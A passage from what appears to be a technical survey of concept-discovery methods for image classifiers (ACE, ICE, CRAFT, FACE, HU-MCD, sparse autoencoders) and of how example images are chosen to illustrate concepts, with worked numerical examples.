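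The resized patches also look unlike the training images. A network trained on whole photographs receives, for example, an enlarged piece of a wheel surrounded by grey. Inception-v3 receives this shade of grey as zero, but *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) argues that such colours often aren't neutral for a network. It also objects that resizing distorts a patch's proportions and discards its original size. Discarding the size has one advantage, which is that ACE could put two car windows in the same cluster even though one was twice as large as the other. The padding could also affect the TCAV step. If the random images are whole photographs, the grey borders help distinguish the patches from them, so the CAV may partly encode the borders.

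Choosing 25 clusters for every class is arbitrary, since a photograph of a city probably contains more concepts than one of a desert. If there are too few clusters, k-means has to merge different concepts, and if there are too many, the same concept appears several times. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, but Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents them differently.

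ACE also uses the network's own activations to decide which patches are alike. This is reasonable for describing the network, and Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier evidence that distances in late layers match human judgements of similarity. However, ACE uses the same distances to identify outliers. It removes patches whose activations are far from the cluster's centre, so it can't remove a patch that looks out of place to a person but has an activation close to the centre. Trimming also makes every cluster look more uniform than it was. Ghorbani and colleagues did find some incoherent concepts, but none among the top five for any of the 100 classes.

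ACE's rules for dropping clusters can remove the shortcuts a user is looking for. In a sample of 50 horse photographs from PASCAL VOC, we would expect about ten to carry the watermark described earlier. Because that is less than a quarter of the sample, ACE would keep a watermark cluster only if it had more than 100 patches, or over ten per watermarked image. ACE would probably discard the cluster before computing a score.

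### Describing a patch as a mixture

K-means puts each patch in exactly one cluster, so a patch of striped hide against grass has to count as either stripes or grass. Matrix factorisation can describe it as some of each. We stack the activations of *n* patches as the rows of a matrix *A* and look for two smaller matrices such that

$$A \approx UW$$

Each of the *r* rows of *W* is a concept direction, and each row of *U* lists how much of every concept one patch contains. The activation of patch *i* is therefore approximately

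$$a_i \approx U_{i1}w_1 + U_{i2}w_2 + \dots + U_{ir}w_r$$

Suppose each activation consists of three numbers, and the vectors for "stripes" and "grass" are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A patch with the activation (2, 2, 3) is one unit of stripes plus one of grass. If these two vectors were cluster centres, k-means would assign the patch only to grass, the nearer centre, and the description would leave out its stripes.

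Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that k-means fits the same formula. It minimises the same error as the other methods, $\lVert A - UW \rVert_F^2$, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *A* and *UW*. The methods differ only in what they allow *U* and *W* to be. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers. The researchers compared the three on ten ImageNet classes, with these results for the last layer of ResNet50:

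| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of zeros in *U* | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | One 1 in each row of *U*, otherwise zeros | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| PCA | Directions in *W* at right angles | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | No negative numbers in *U* or *W* | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

Instability was measured by extracting concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, matching each concept with its closest counterpart, and calculating how much their directions differed.

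PCA provably has the lowest error for any given number of directions, but its directions are hard to interpret. It might describe our patches with a direction like "stripes minus grass", which no picture can show. Fel and colleagues add that PCA finds directions of variation, so it can miss a concept that every image contains, such as a dog's head in pictures of dogs. NMF can only add concepts together, which tends to produce recognisable parts with little loss of accuracy. K-means is the most stable of the three and the least accurate.

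NMF only works on activations without negative numbers. Many image networks produce these because their non-linear step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Other networks don't, so *Archetypal SAE* (2025) uses modified versions of NMF that accept negative activations. NMF's solution is also generally not unique. Algorithms alternate between solving for *U* with *W* fixed and solving for *W* with *U* fixed until the error stops falling, and the result can depend on the starting values.

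### ICE and CRAFT

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. ICE applies NMF without cutting up the image. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 represents a photograph as a 7 by 7 grid of positions, each with 2,048 numbers. ICE uses each position's list of numbers as a row of *A*. The network processes only whole photographs, so there are no grey borders or enlarged patches.

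After this layer, the network only averages over positions and applies one linear step. If *v* holds the weights of that step for one class, $\bar{u}$ is an image's average amount of each concept, and $\bar{e}$ is the average of what the factorisation fails to reconstruct, then

$$\text{logit} = \bar{u}Wv + \bar{e}v + b$$

Each entry of *Wv* is a concept's weight, the amount that one unit of the concept adds to the logit, and it is the same for every image. ICE therefore gives the size of a concept's effect, whereas a TCAV score at this layer can only be 0 or 1 (see the previous section). ICE can also give a local explanation for a single photograph by multiplying each concept's weight by the amount of that concept in the photograph.

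Since *UW* is a set of activations, we can feed it into the rest of the network and check whether the prediction changes. ACE can't be checked this way because it discards most patches and never reconstructs an activation. Zhang and colleagues ran this check for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 species of birds, with between 5 and 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the original activations with the NMF or PCA reconstruction reduced the classifier's accuracy by 2% to 5%. In a study with human participants, however, PCA's concepts were the hardest to recognise.

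*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) returned to patches but replaced ACE's segments with rectangular crops. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so a resized crop is closer to their training images than a segment surrounded by grey. CRAFT averages each crop's activation over positions and then applies NMF. It also selects images by the network's prediction rather than the human label, so a photograph that the network misclassifies as a shovel helps to explain "shovel".

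Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for finding concepts tied to a location, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom would be two concepts. This is hard to reconcile with ICE's formula, which puts every position into one matrix and finds a single set of directions for all of them. ICE would separate the two only if the network represented grass differently at the top and bottom.

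CRAFT handles the choice of layer more usefully, by analysing more than one when needed. Near the end of a network, activations of the same class move closer together, and concepts that were separate in earlier layers merge. When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

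CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with a Sobol index, which measures how much of the variation in an output comes from one input. The method multiplies each concept's amounts by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the resulting logit *Y*. The index for concept *j* is

$$S_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim j})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim j}$ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the variation that remains, on average, when only concept *j* changes. If $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1, whereas TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1 because both raise the logit. The index has no sign, though. With $Y = 3M_1 - 3M_2$, both concepts get 0.5, although one supports the class and the other counts against it.

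On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices lowered the logit faster than removing them in the order of their TCAV scores. The test somewhat favours the Sobol index because it reduces concept amounts to zero, and the index is also calculated by reducing those amounts. TCAV instead measures the response to a small increase.

### Keeping the network's predictions

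Even a small reconstruction error can change the network's prediction if it lies in a direction that later layers weight heavily. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, took images that ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", the network then recognised only 40% of the images.

FACE adds a penalty for changed predictions to the NMF objective:

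$$\min_{U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

Here *p* holds the class probabilities from the original activations and *q* those from the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the original logits for zebra, horse and cab are 4, 2 and 1, and the reconstruction raises the horse logit to 3. The label is still "zebra", but its probability falls from 84% to 71% and the divergence is about 0.065. Keeping the divergence small limits how far the probabilities can move, because the sum of their absolute changes is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

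Bhusal and colleagues compared four methods on ResNet-34 and ten ImageNet classes. Their deletion score measures how much accuracy falls as they remove concepts in order of importance, and their insertion score measures how quickly accuracy recovers as they add concepts to an empty activation. Higher is better for both. ACE produces no reconstruction, so the first two columns don't apply to it.

| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
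|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | – | – | 0.691 | 0.510 |
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

ICE reconstructs the activations most accurately but preserves the predictions least well, which supports the argument that the two goals differ. FACE has the best results in the other three columns. A high insertion or deletion score doesn't prove that a set of concepts is good. A method that put everything distinctive about a class into a single direction would score very well on both, because adding or removing that direction would decide the prediction, but it would reveal nothing about the parts.

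The new penalty also probably doesn't explain FACE's advantage on ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues favour a weight of λ = 10⁻⁵ there, so with a divergence of about 0.3, the penalty adds about 0.000003 to the total. The algorithm stops once the total changes by less than 0.001. When they tested different weights, the divergence was 0.302 at 10⁻⁵ and the same at 10⁻²⁵, a weight so small that the penalty is effectively absent. Larger weights made the divergence worse, raising it to 0.476 at λ = 1 and 1.744 at λ = 10⁵. The researchers suggest that matching probabilities over 1,000 classes is difficult.

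The starting values had a much larger effect. For the class "golf", calculating them from the activations instead of choosing them at random reduced the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09, raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92, and raised the similarity between concepts found in different subsets of the data from 0.64 to 0.84. Much of the difference between FACE and the older methods may therefore come from how FACE carries out the factorisation.

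The penalty seems to matter more for CelebA, a collection of face photographs, where the network had only four classes and the researchers used λ = 10⁵. FACE's divergence there was 0.021, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT, but its deletion score was only slightly higher (0.635 versus 0.604). Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people understand FACE's concepts, and they acknowledge that the penalty could make the concepts harder to understand.

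### Better segments and concepts with several dimensions

Grobrügge and colleagues kept ACE's idea of meaningful segments but tried to improve how the images are segmented. Their method, HU-MCD, uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network trained to outline objects and parts, and keeps every segment that covers at least 1% of the image. They ran it on 400 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. The number of clusters depends on the average number of segments per image, whereas ACE fixed it at 25.

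HU-MCD avoids grey padding by passing a mask through the network along with the image. At each layer, the mask marks which values depend on the segment, and the method discards those that depend only on the surroundings. The first layer, however, receives the full image, because masking there could erase the outline of a small object such as a tyre. This lets in a narrow band of the surroundings, which could reveal the shape of an animal when the segment should contain only the background. HU-MCD therefore shrinks any segment that covers more than a quarter of the image.

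The other change comes from Vielhaben, Bluecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD)*. In their method a concept can have several directions, in the way that a plane has two. "Wheel" might need one direction for spokes and another for tyres. The algorithm groups activations that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace and then uses PCA to find the main directions of each group. An activation φ becomes a sum of one part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers:

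$$\phi = \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_r + \phi_\perp$$

At the last layer, where the logit is $v \cdot \phi + b$, it splits in the same way:

$$\text{logit} = v \cdot \phi_1 + \dots + v \cdot \phi_r + v \cdot \phi_\perp + b$$

Grobrügge and colleagues call this the completeness relation and see it as a major advantage over ACE. But the sum is exact for any choice of subspaces, even meaningless ones, so its exactness isn't evidence that the concepts are right. The size of the remainder is more informative. In one of their examples, the concepts account for 0.66 of the class's weights, which leaves about a third unexplained. However, a method can shrink the remainder by giving each concept more directions.

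In tests on 500 photographs, the researchers masked or revealed concepts in the image itself, in order of importance. HU-MCD's ranking predicted the effect on accuracy better than ACE's and about as well as or better than MCD's. When they revealed concepts on a fully masked image, ACE's ranking did little better than a random order. Participants in their study also found HU-MCD's concepts easier to recognise. HU-MCD's importance scores work only at layers where every later step is linear, so in practice it explains the end of the network.

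Using SAM also has a drawback. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clearer concepts partly to the human-drawn outlines in SAM's training data, so human ideas about what counts as a thing now affect the list of candidates, which ACE was supposed to avoid. *ConceptScope* (2025) reports that HU-MCD finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes. HU-MCD could therefore produce a very readable explanation in terms of objects for a network that relies on texture.

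### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far usually look for a few dozen concepts in one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from a whole image collection. It consists of an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a long list of amounts *z*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma(Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c$$

The columns of *D* are the concept directions, so *z* corresponds to a row of *U* and *D* to *W* turned on its side. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

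$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

where *R* penalises the use of many directions at once. A common alternative is to let σ keep only the *K* largest amounts and set the rest to zero. There can be more directions than numbers in the activation, which PCA doesn't allow, because each image uses only a few of them.

Autoencoders are practical for large collections because they can learn from one small batch of data at a time, which *Archetypal SAE* notes the usual algorithms for k-means, PCA and NMF generally can't do. Their concepts can also be more specific. HU-MCD finds "airplane", while the autoencoder in *ConceptScope* separates commercial aircraft from military ones, and landing from flying. But *Archetypal SAE* identifies instability as a weakness of these models. If retraining produces different directions, it is hard to treat any one set as the network's own concepts.

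Thousands of separate directions also don't show how concepts relate to each other. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train one autoencoder on activations of small image regions and another on the activation of the whole image. For a CLIP vision transformer, the first has 8,192 directions, of which 12 can be active in a region, and the second has 2,048, of which 64 can be active in an image. They then learn a matrix *C* that predicts the whole-image amounts from the regional ones:

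$$z_G \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(C\bar{z}_L + b)$$

Here $\bar{z}_L$ pools the regional amounts over the image. The entries of *C* can't be negative and most are zero, so *C* links each whole-image concept, such as "street", to a few regional ones, such as cars or a crosswalk. Because training all three components together can be unstable, Benou and Riklin Raviv train the autoencoders first, freeze them while they learn *C*, and then alternate between adjusting the regional autoencoder and *C*.

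They tested the links on Part-ImageNet, whose labels specify, for example, that birds have heads, bodies, wings, feet and tails. They used the labels to find the direction that best matched each of 11 categories and each part, then checked which pairs *C* connected. In the better of two versions, *C* recovered 89% of the correct links, and 90% of the links it contained were correct. Linking concepts by how often they occurred together recovered 63% of the correct links, and 83% of the links it made were correct.

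This is good evidence that learning the links works better than counting joint occurrences. It is weaker evidence about the autoencoders' directions in general, because the test used only the direction, out of thousands, that best matched each label. A link also doesn't show how the network computes anything. *C* is a separate model trained to predict one set of activations from another, and it could connect two things just because they often appear together in photographs.

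The directions still need names, and because there can be thousands of them, researchers increasingly use other models to name them. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to find directions in CLIP, then collect the images in which each direction is strongest. A multimodal language model describes these images, and a language model summarises the descriptions as candidate names and scores the names. The researchers then select a set of concepts that can reconstruct CLIP's activations and build a classifier from these concepts. This classifier averaged 87.0% accuracy over 11 tasks, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier trained directly on the activations.

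The explanation applies to the new classifier, which uses CLIP's representations of the concept names in place of the autoencoder's directions. The selection also depends on a view of what a good concept ought to be, because Gong and colleagues instruct the language model to give low scores to shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background, and then remove low-scoring concepts. This makes sense for building a classifier that people can trust, but for describing an existing one it would remove some of the concepts that most need checking.

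## How images are chosen to show a concept

Most people will see a concept as a grid of perhaps nine pictures chosen from thousands of candidates, whichever method is used to find the concept. Two grids for the same direction can suggest different concepts, depending on where the pictures come from, how they are ranked, whether the grid shows whole photographs or patches, how many it shows, and whether it includes weak examples.

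Suppose a direction in some layer responds both to the colour red and to cars. An image's response is how far its activation extends along that direction. A red object adds 6 to the response, a car adds 3, and other details shift it by up to 0.5. We have a pool of 10,000 photographs and count an image as active if its response is above 1.

| Photographs | Number | Response | Top nine | Nine random active images (average) | Three from each level |
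|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cars | 100 | about 9 | 9 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Other red objects | 900 | about 6 | 0 | 6.75 | 3 |
| Cars in other colours | 200 | about 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Neither | 8,800 | about 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who saw only the top nine images would conclude that the direction detects red cars. Nine images drawn at random from the 1,200 active ones would mostly show apples, post boxes and other red things, and about 46% of such grids would contain no red car. The top nine would also look the same if cars added 6 and red added 3, or if the network responded only to red cars. A random sample rules out the second alternative but not the first, because reversing the weights would leave the same 1,200 images active. To tell all three cases apart, we need images from each response level, with the response printed beside each image.

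The pool from which images are drawn also limits what a grid can show. If every photograph came from a car dealer's website, even a random sample would contain only cars. ACE takes its patches from images of a single class, so its grids can't show what outside that class produces similar activations.

### Ranking by strength of response

The usual rule is to show the images with the strongest response. A channel in a convolutional network responds separately at each position in the image, so the rule first has to combine these numbers. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe two ways to do it:

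$$T_{sum}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x), \qquad T_{max}(x) = \max_i z_i(x)$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the response at position *i*. A field of poppies with a response of 2 at each of 20 positions has a sum of 40 and a maximum of 2. A dark street with a single red traffic light might have a response of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere, so both its sum and its maximum are 10. The sum ranks the poppies first, and the maximum ranks the traffic light first. Images chosen by the maximum can be hard to interpret, because the concept may occupy only a small part of the photograph.

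Achtibat and colleagues therefore crop each photograph to the region that can affect the strongest position. They can also hide the pixels in the crop that contribute less than 40% as much as the most important one. Each step makes the grid easier to read but removes context. A crop of shiny red metal doesn't show whether it came from a car, which is a good reason to show each patch next to its source photograph, as ACE does.

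*Circuit Insights* (2025), a paper on language models, mentions earlier findings that using more than 5 to 10 top examples does little to improve a description. One of its comparison methods instead draws 15 examples at random from the top 1,000. In our pool of 10,000 photographs, the top 1,000 are exactly the red objects, so this method would work well. But a pool a hundred times larger with the same proportions would contain 10,000 red cars, and the top 1,000 would all be red cars again.

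### Cluster centres, random draws and CAVs

A k-means cluster has no direction along which to rank patches, so ACE shows the patches nearest the cluster's centre. Suppose a cluster contains 80 wheels and 20 headlights. Its centre is four-fifths of the way from the average headlight to the average wheel, and the 40 patches nearest to it will probably all be wheels. A reader who sees only those patches would wrongly conclude that the cluster contains nothing but wheels.

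Patches drawn at random from the cluster would include headlights in proportion to their number, but a small grid can still miss a minority. If a tenth of a large cluster shows something different, nine random patches have a 39% chance of including none of it. It takes 29 patches to bring that chance below 5%.

With a CAV, we can rank images by the cosine similarity between an image's activation *a* and the vector *v*:

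$$\cos(a, v) = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$$

Kim and colleagues sorted photographs that they had not used to train the CAV. They learned a "CEO" vector from ImageNet pictures and used it to sort images of stripes. The three most similar images were all pinstripes, which may relate to the suits or ties a CEO might wear. When they sorted images of neckties with a "model women" vector, the top three all showed women wearing neckties. They also displayed the least similar images so viewers could compare the two ends of the ranking.

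Kim and colleagues use the sorted images to check that a CAV matches its intended concept, and suggest that sorting could also reveal biases in the example images. The top three pictures are weak evidence of a match. Any ranking of striped images puts some of them first, and pinstripes might come first even if the vector represented dark cloth or office lighting. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the activation. If the CAV is (1, 0), an image with activation (1, 0) has a similarity of 1, and one with activation (10, 5) has a similarity of 0.89. The first image ranks higher even though the second activation extends ten times as far along the CAV.

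### Ranking by contribution to the output

A network can respond strongly to something and make little use of it for the prediction at hand. Achtibat and colleagues therefore rank images by how much a channel contributed to the class logit. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the logit and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron, meaning a unit that produces one of the numbers in an activation, divides its share among its inputs:

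$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{m} a_m w_{mj}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron *j*, $a_i$ is the value of input *i*, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs supplied 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2.

Concept Relevance Propagation traces only the relevance that passes through a chosen channel. If a channel responds to fur, the method can show where fur appears in a photograph and how much it contributed to the logit for "dog". Relevance maximisation then ranks images by this contribution, using either its sum or its maximum over positions.

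For a photograph of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, an ordinary relevance map highlighted the bird's head. Separate maps for each channel linked the head to a red spot and black eyes, and the torso to dots. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, which the ordinary map did not make clear. The names "red spot" and "dots" are the researchers' interpretations of the image grids, so the usual problems with choosing and reading grids also apply to them.

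Relevance maximisation can produce a different grid for each class. The grid for the channel in our example might show strawberries for one class and fire engines for another. This helps explain a particular class, but it leaves out images that activate the channel without affecting that class. The ranking also depends on how LRP divides relevance, and the basic formula can assign very large values when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If the inputs contribute 10 and −9, their sum is 1, so they receive 10 times and −9 times the neuron's relevance. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator to limit these values.

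### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The best-known criticism of top examples comes from work on language. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model. One neuron's top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were all questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

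Across four text collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also showed annotators the top sentences for random directions and some sets of randomly chosen sentences, without saying which sets were randomly chosen. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the randomly chosen sets.

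Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the activation space. Each text collection occupies its own region, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction are therefore likely to share something, even if the direction has no consistent meaning. If image networks behave the same way, a coherent grid is poor evidence for a concept unless grids for random directions look less coherent. The researchers did find some directions whose meaning held across all four collections, and they recommended looking for the same illusion in images.

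Their experiment changed the pool but always used the strongest examples. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) tested whether weaker examples from the same pool reveal something different. They trained a small network to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts in simple images. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest logit for "square" were all large squares, with no sign that position mattered. In a random sample of six images whose logit was near zero, three were other shapes on the left, the position the network had learned to associate with squares.

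Someone who saw only the top six images would have missed the bias. Those squares were large and easy to classify, so the network didn't need position to give them a high logit. Position had a more visible influence when the shape was harder to classify. Six images are a small sample, but the researchers had planted the bias and knew what to look for. They also report that retraining with images from the middle of the range made networks less reliant on shortcuts in collections of face and bird images.

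Larger networks also give mixed results outside the top examples. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces a method for naming neurons, samples images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of responses for some of the most interpretable neurons in two networks. The names fit the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider ranges are only loosely related to them. Colour names fit the wider ranges better than names for more complex concepts do.

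*CLIP-Dissect* points out that the image collection contains few examples of each complex concept, which could produce this result even with a perfect detector. In a pool of 50,000 images with 50 from each class, a neuron that detected one class perfectly could fill only the top 0.1% with that class, so at least 90% of the top 1% would show something else. Sampling by percentage can therefore make a neuron look less specific than it is, and it helps to know how strong the responses were.

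*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measures how often neurons with a given label respond to images of other things. For "building", 43% of these images, which came from a Google search, produced some activation. The share fell to 12% at an activation threshold of 20%, 2% at 40% and 0.2% at 60%. For "faucet and flusher", it fell from 79% at the lowest threshold to 2% at the highest.

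A random draw from all active images can also mislead. Suppose one photograph in a hundred shows a building, and all of these activate the "building" neuron. If 43% of the others activate it too, a random sample will contain about 43 images without a building for every image with one. Many of those 43 responses may be too weak to matter much, since a response a tenth as strong adds a tenth as much to the sums in the next layer. Sampling from several levels of response and printing the level beside each image seems better than either extreme.

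A network can also be built to have misleading top examples. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes one way, which is to suppress a unit's normal response to about 95% of natural images, so that the top examples no longer match what the unit usually detects. This proves only that top examples are not guaranteed to show what a unit usually detects. In an ordinary network, top examples have an advantage over artificial images generated to maximise a response, because the network processes them in the same way as other natural images.

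### Prototypes and criticisms

A grid can also include images that its typical examples represent poorly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call these images criticisms in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. Their method, MMD-critic, first chooses prototypes to summarise a collection and then selects examples that the prototypes represent poorly.

Jitkrittum (2017), in lecture slides on the paper, gives the quantity that the prototypes should maximise. For a collection of *n* images and a set *S* of *m* prototypes, it is

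$$J(S) = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} k(x_i, x_j)$$

where *k* measures how similar two images are. The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many images in the collection, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble each other. The algorithm adds one prototype at a time, always choosing the one that raises *J* most. Under certain conditions on *k*, the result is provably at least 63% as good as the best possible set.

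To find criticisms, the method compares an image's average similarity to the whole collection with its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in S} k(x, x_j)$$

Suppose 40% of a collection of dog photographs show standing dogs, 40% show dogs lying down, and 20% show dogs in costumes. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *k* be 1 for two images of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The best two prototypes are one standing dog and one lying dog. Then *f* is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for standing and lying dogs, and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for dogs in costumes. MMD-critic picks a dog in a costume as a criticism because *f* has the largest absolute value there. An extra term favours criticisms that differ from each other, which keeps them from all showing the same costume.

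Kim, Khanna and Koyejo applied this method to photographs of two dog breeds from ImageNet, using 2,048 numbers from a trained network to represent each one. Jitkrittum shows that the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes, all of which a grid of typical dogs would have left out.

MMD-critic summarises a set of images but doesn't by itself explain what a network does with them. To describe a concept, we could run it on all the images that activate a direction. Because the method ignores the sign of *f*, it can also pick criticisms of a kind that the prototypes over-represent, so a criticism isn't always something missing from the grid. If two things look different to people but produce similar activations in the network, *k* will be high for them, and neither will appear as a criticism of the other.

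### Prototypes for predictions

The grids described so far show one concept at a time, although a prediction usually depends on many. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, choose images that represent typical combinations of concepts. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), starts by computing the relevance of every channel in a layer for each training image of a class. This gives one list of contributions, ν, per image. PCX then describes how these lists are distributed with a Gaussian mixture:

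$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\ \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Each term is a bell-shaped cloud of points with centre $\mu_i$. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes the cloud's width and tilt, and $\lambda_i$ is its share of the class. Flamingos standing in water might form one cloud and flamingos seen close up another. The centre is an average and usually doesn't correspond to a real photograph, so PCX shows the training image nearest to it.

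Subtracting the prototype's concept relevances from those of a new image shows how the prediction differs from the usual pattern. For one photograph of a flamingo, red contributed 1.3% of the relevance, compared with 4.3% for the prototype, and water contributed 4.3%, compared with 2.3%, so the network relied less on colour and more on background than usual. The mixture model also gives each prediction a likelihood, which helps to find unusual predictions automatically.

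Dreyer and colleagues examined the ImageNet class "carton" and found that the most relevant concept for its prototype was a grey Chinese watermark spread over the whole image. They also found a group of training images far from the prototype that showed cats sitting in cartons. The network used features of the cats as evidence for "carton". When they allowed more prototypes, the cat images got their own prototype. With too few prototypes, these images would have gone unnoticed unless someone looked at the outliers.

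Using more prototypes covers the data better, but the prototypes then change more when the researchers use different subsets of the images. The clouds can also be hard to estimate. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, so a full matrix $\Sigma_i$ has 131,328 separate entries, while an ImageNet class has only about 1,200 training images. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with little data.

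They also compared contributions with plain activations for making prototypes. In one test, they made a prototype for each of eight related animal classes and used the prototypes to classify new images. Averaged over VGG16's layers, contribution prototypes classified 56% of the images correctly, compared with 25% for prototypes based on average activations and 12.5% for random guessing. The activation prototypes were more stable, with a similarity of 99% between subsets of the data, compared with 92% for the contribution prototypes. Contributions to a class should be good at separating classes, so the test supports using them to describe predictions, but it doesn't show that they are better for describing everything a channel detects.

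### Several patches for one prototype

A single image that represents a typical prediction can't show which of its properties matters. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) address this problem in prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its patches with prototypes learned in training. Earlier prototype networks showed each prototype as one patch from a training image. If the patch is a blue bird's head, a person can't tell whether the network is comparing colour or shape.

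Their design, ProtoConcepts, replaces the single point in activation space with a ball that can contain many training patches. If the ball has centre *c* and radius *r*, and *g* is a function that falls as distance grows, the similarity of a patch *z* to the prototype is

$$s(z) = \min\big(g(\lVert z - c \rVert),\ g(r)\big)$$

Outside the ball, a patch's similarity to the prototype increases as the patch gets closer to the centre. The network gives every patch inside the ball the same similarity, $g(r)$, so they are all equally accurate pictures of the prototype.

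During training, one penalty pulls several prototypes of the correct class towards the patches of each image, and another keeps the balls small. Prototypes whose balls end up empty have no picture, and the researchers remove them. In a version with 202 prototypes for 200 bird species, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 prototypes with pictures, and removing the others lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. A radius of 4.5 left 188 prototypes and gave an accuracy of 85.2%, close to the original design's 85.5%. A radius of 5.0 kept all 202, but Ma and colleagues warn that overly large balls collect patches with little in common.

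The ProtoConcepts paper uses the male ruby-throated hummingbird as an example. The older design showed a single patch with a red throat, which suggests that the network looks for red. ProtoConcepts showed several patches with red or grey throats. All of them had a grey head and a change of colour towards a white breast, so the prototype seems to represent something broader than a red throat.

Showing several patches helps only if they differ in the features the viewer might confuse. If every patch in the ball shows a blue head of the same shape, the viewer still can't separate colour from shape. ProtoConcepts also requires training the network in this form from the start, so it can't describe an existing classifier, which TCAV and ACE were designed to do.

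### Collages that compare two networks

Grids of top examples are particularly unreliable for comparing networks, because two concepts can have the same top images but unrelated responses to all the others. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) point this out in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, and their method, RSVC, chooses images that show where two networks disagree.

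RSVC first uses CRAFT to find ten concepts per class in each network, which gives the amount of every concept in every patch. It then tries to predict the first network's concept amounts, $U_1$, from the second network's activations, $A_2$, with a linear model:

$$A_2 M \approx U_1$$

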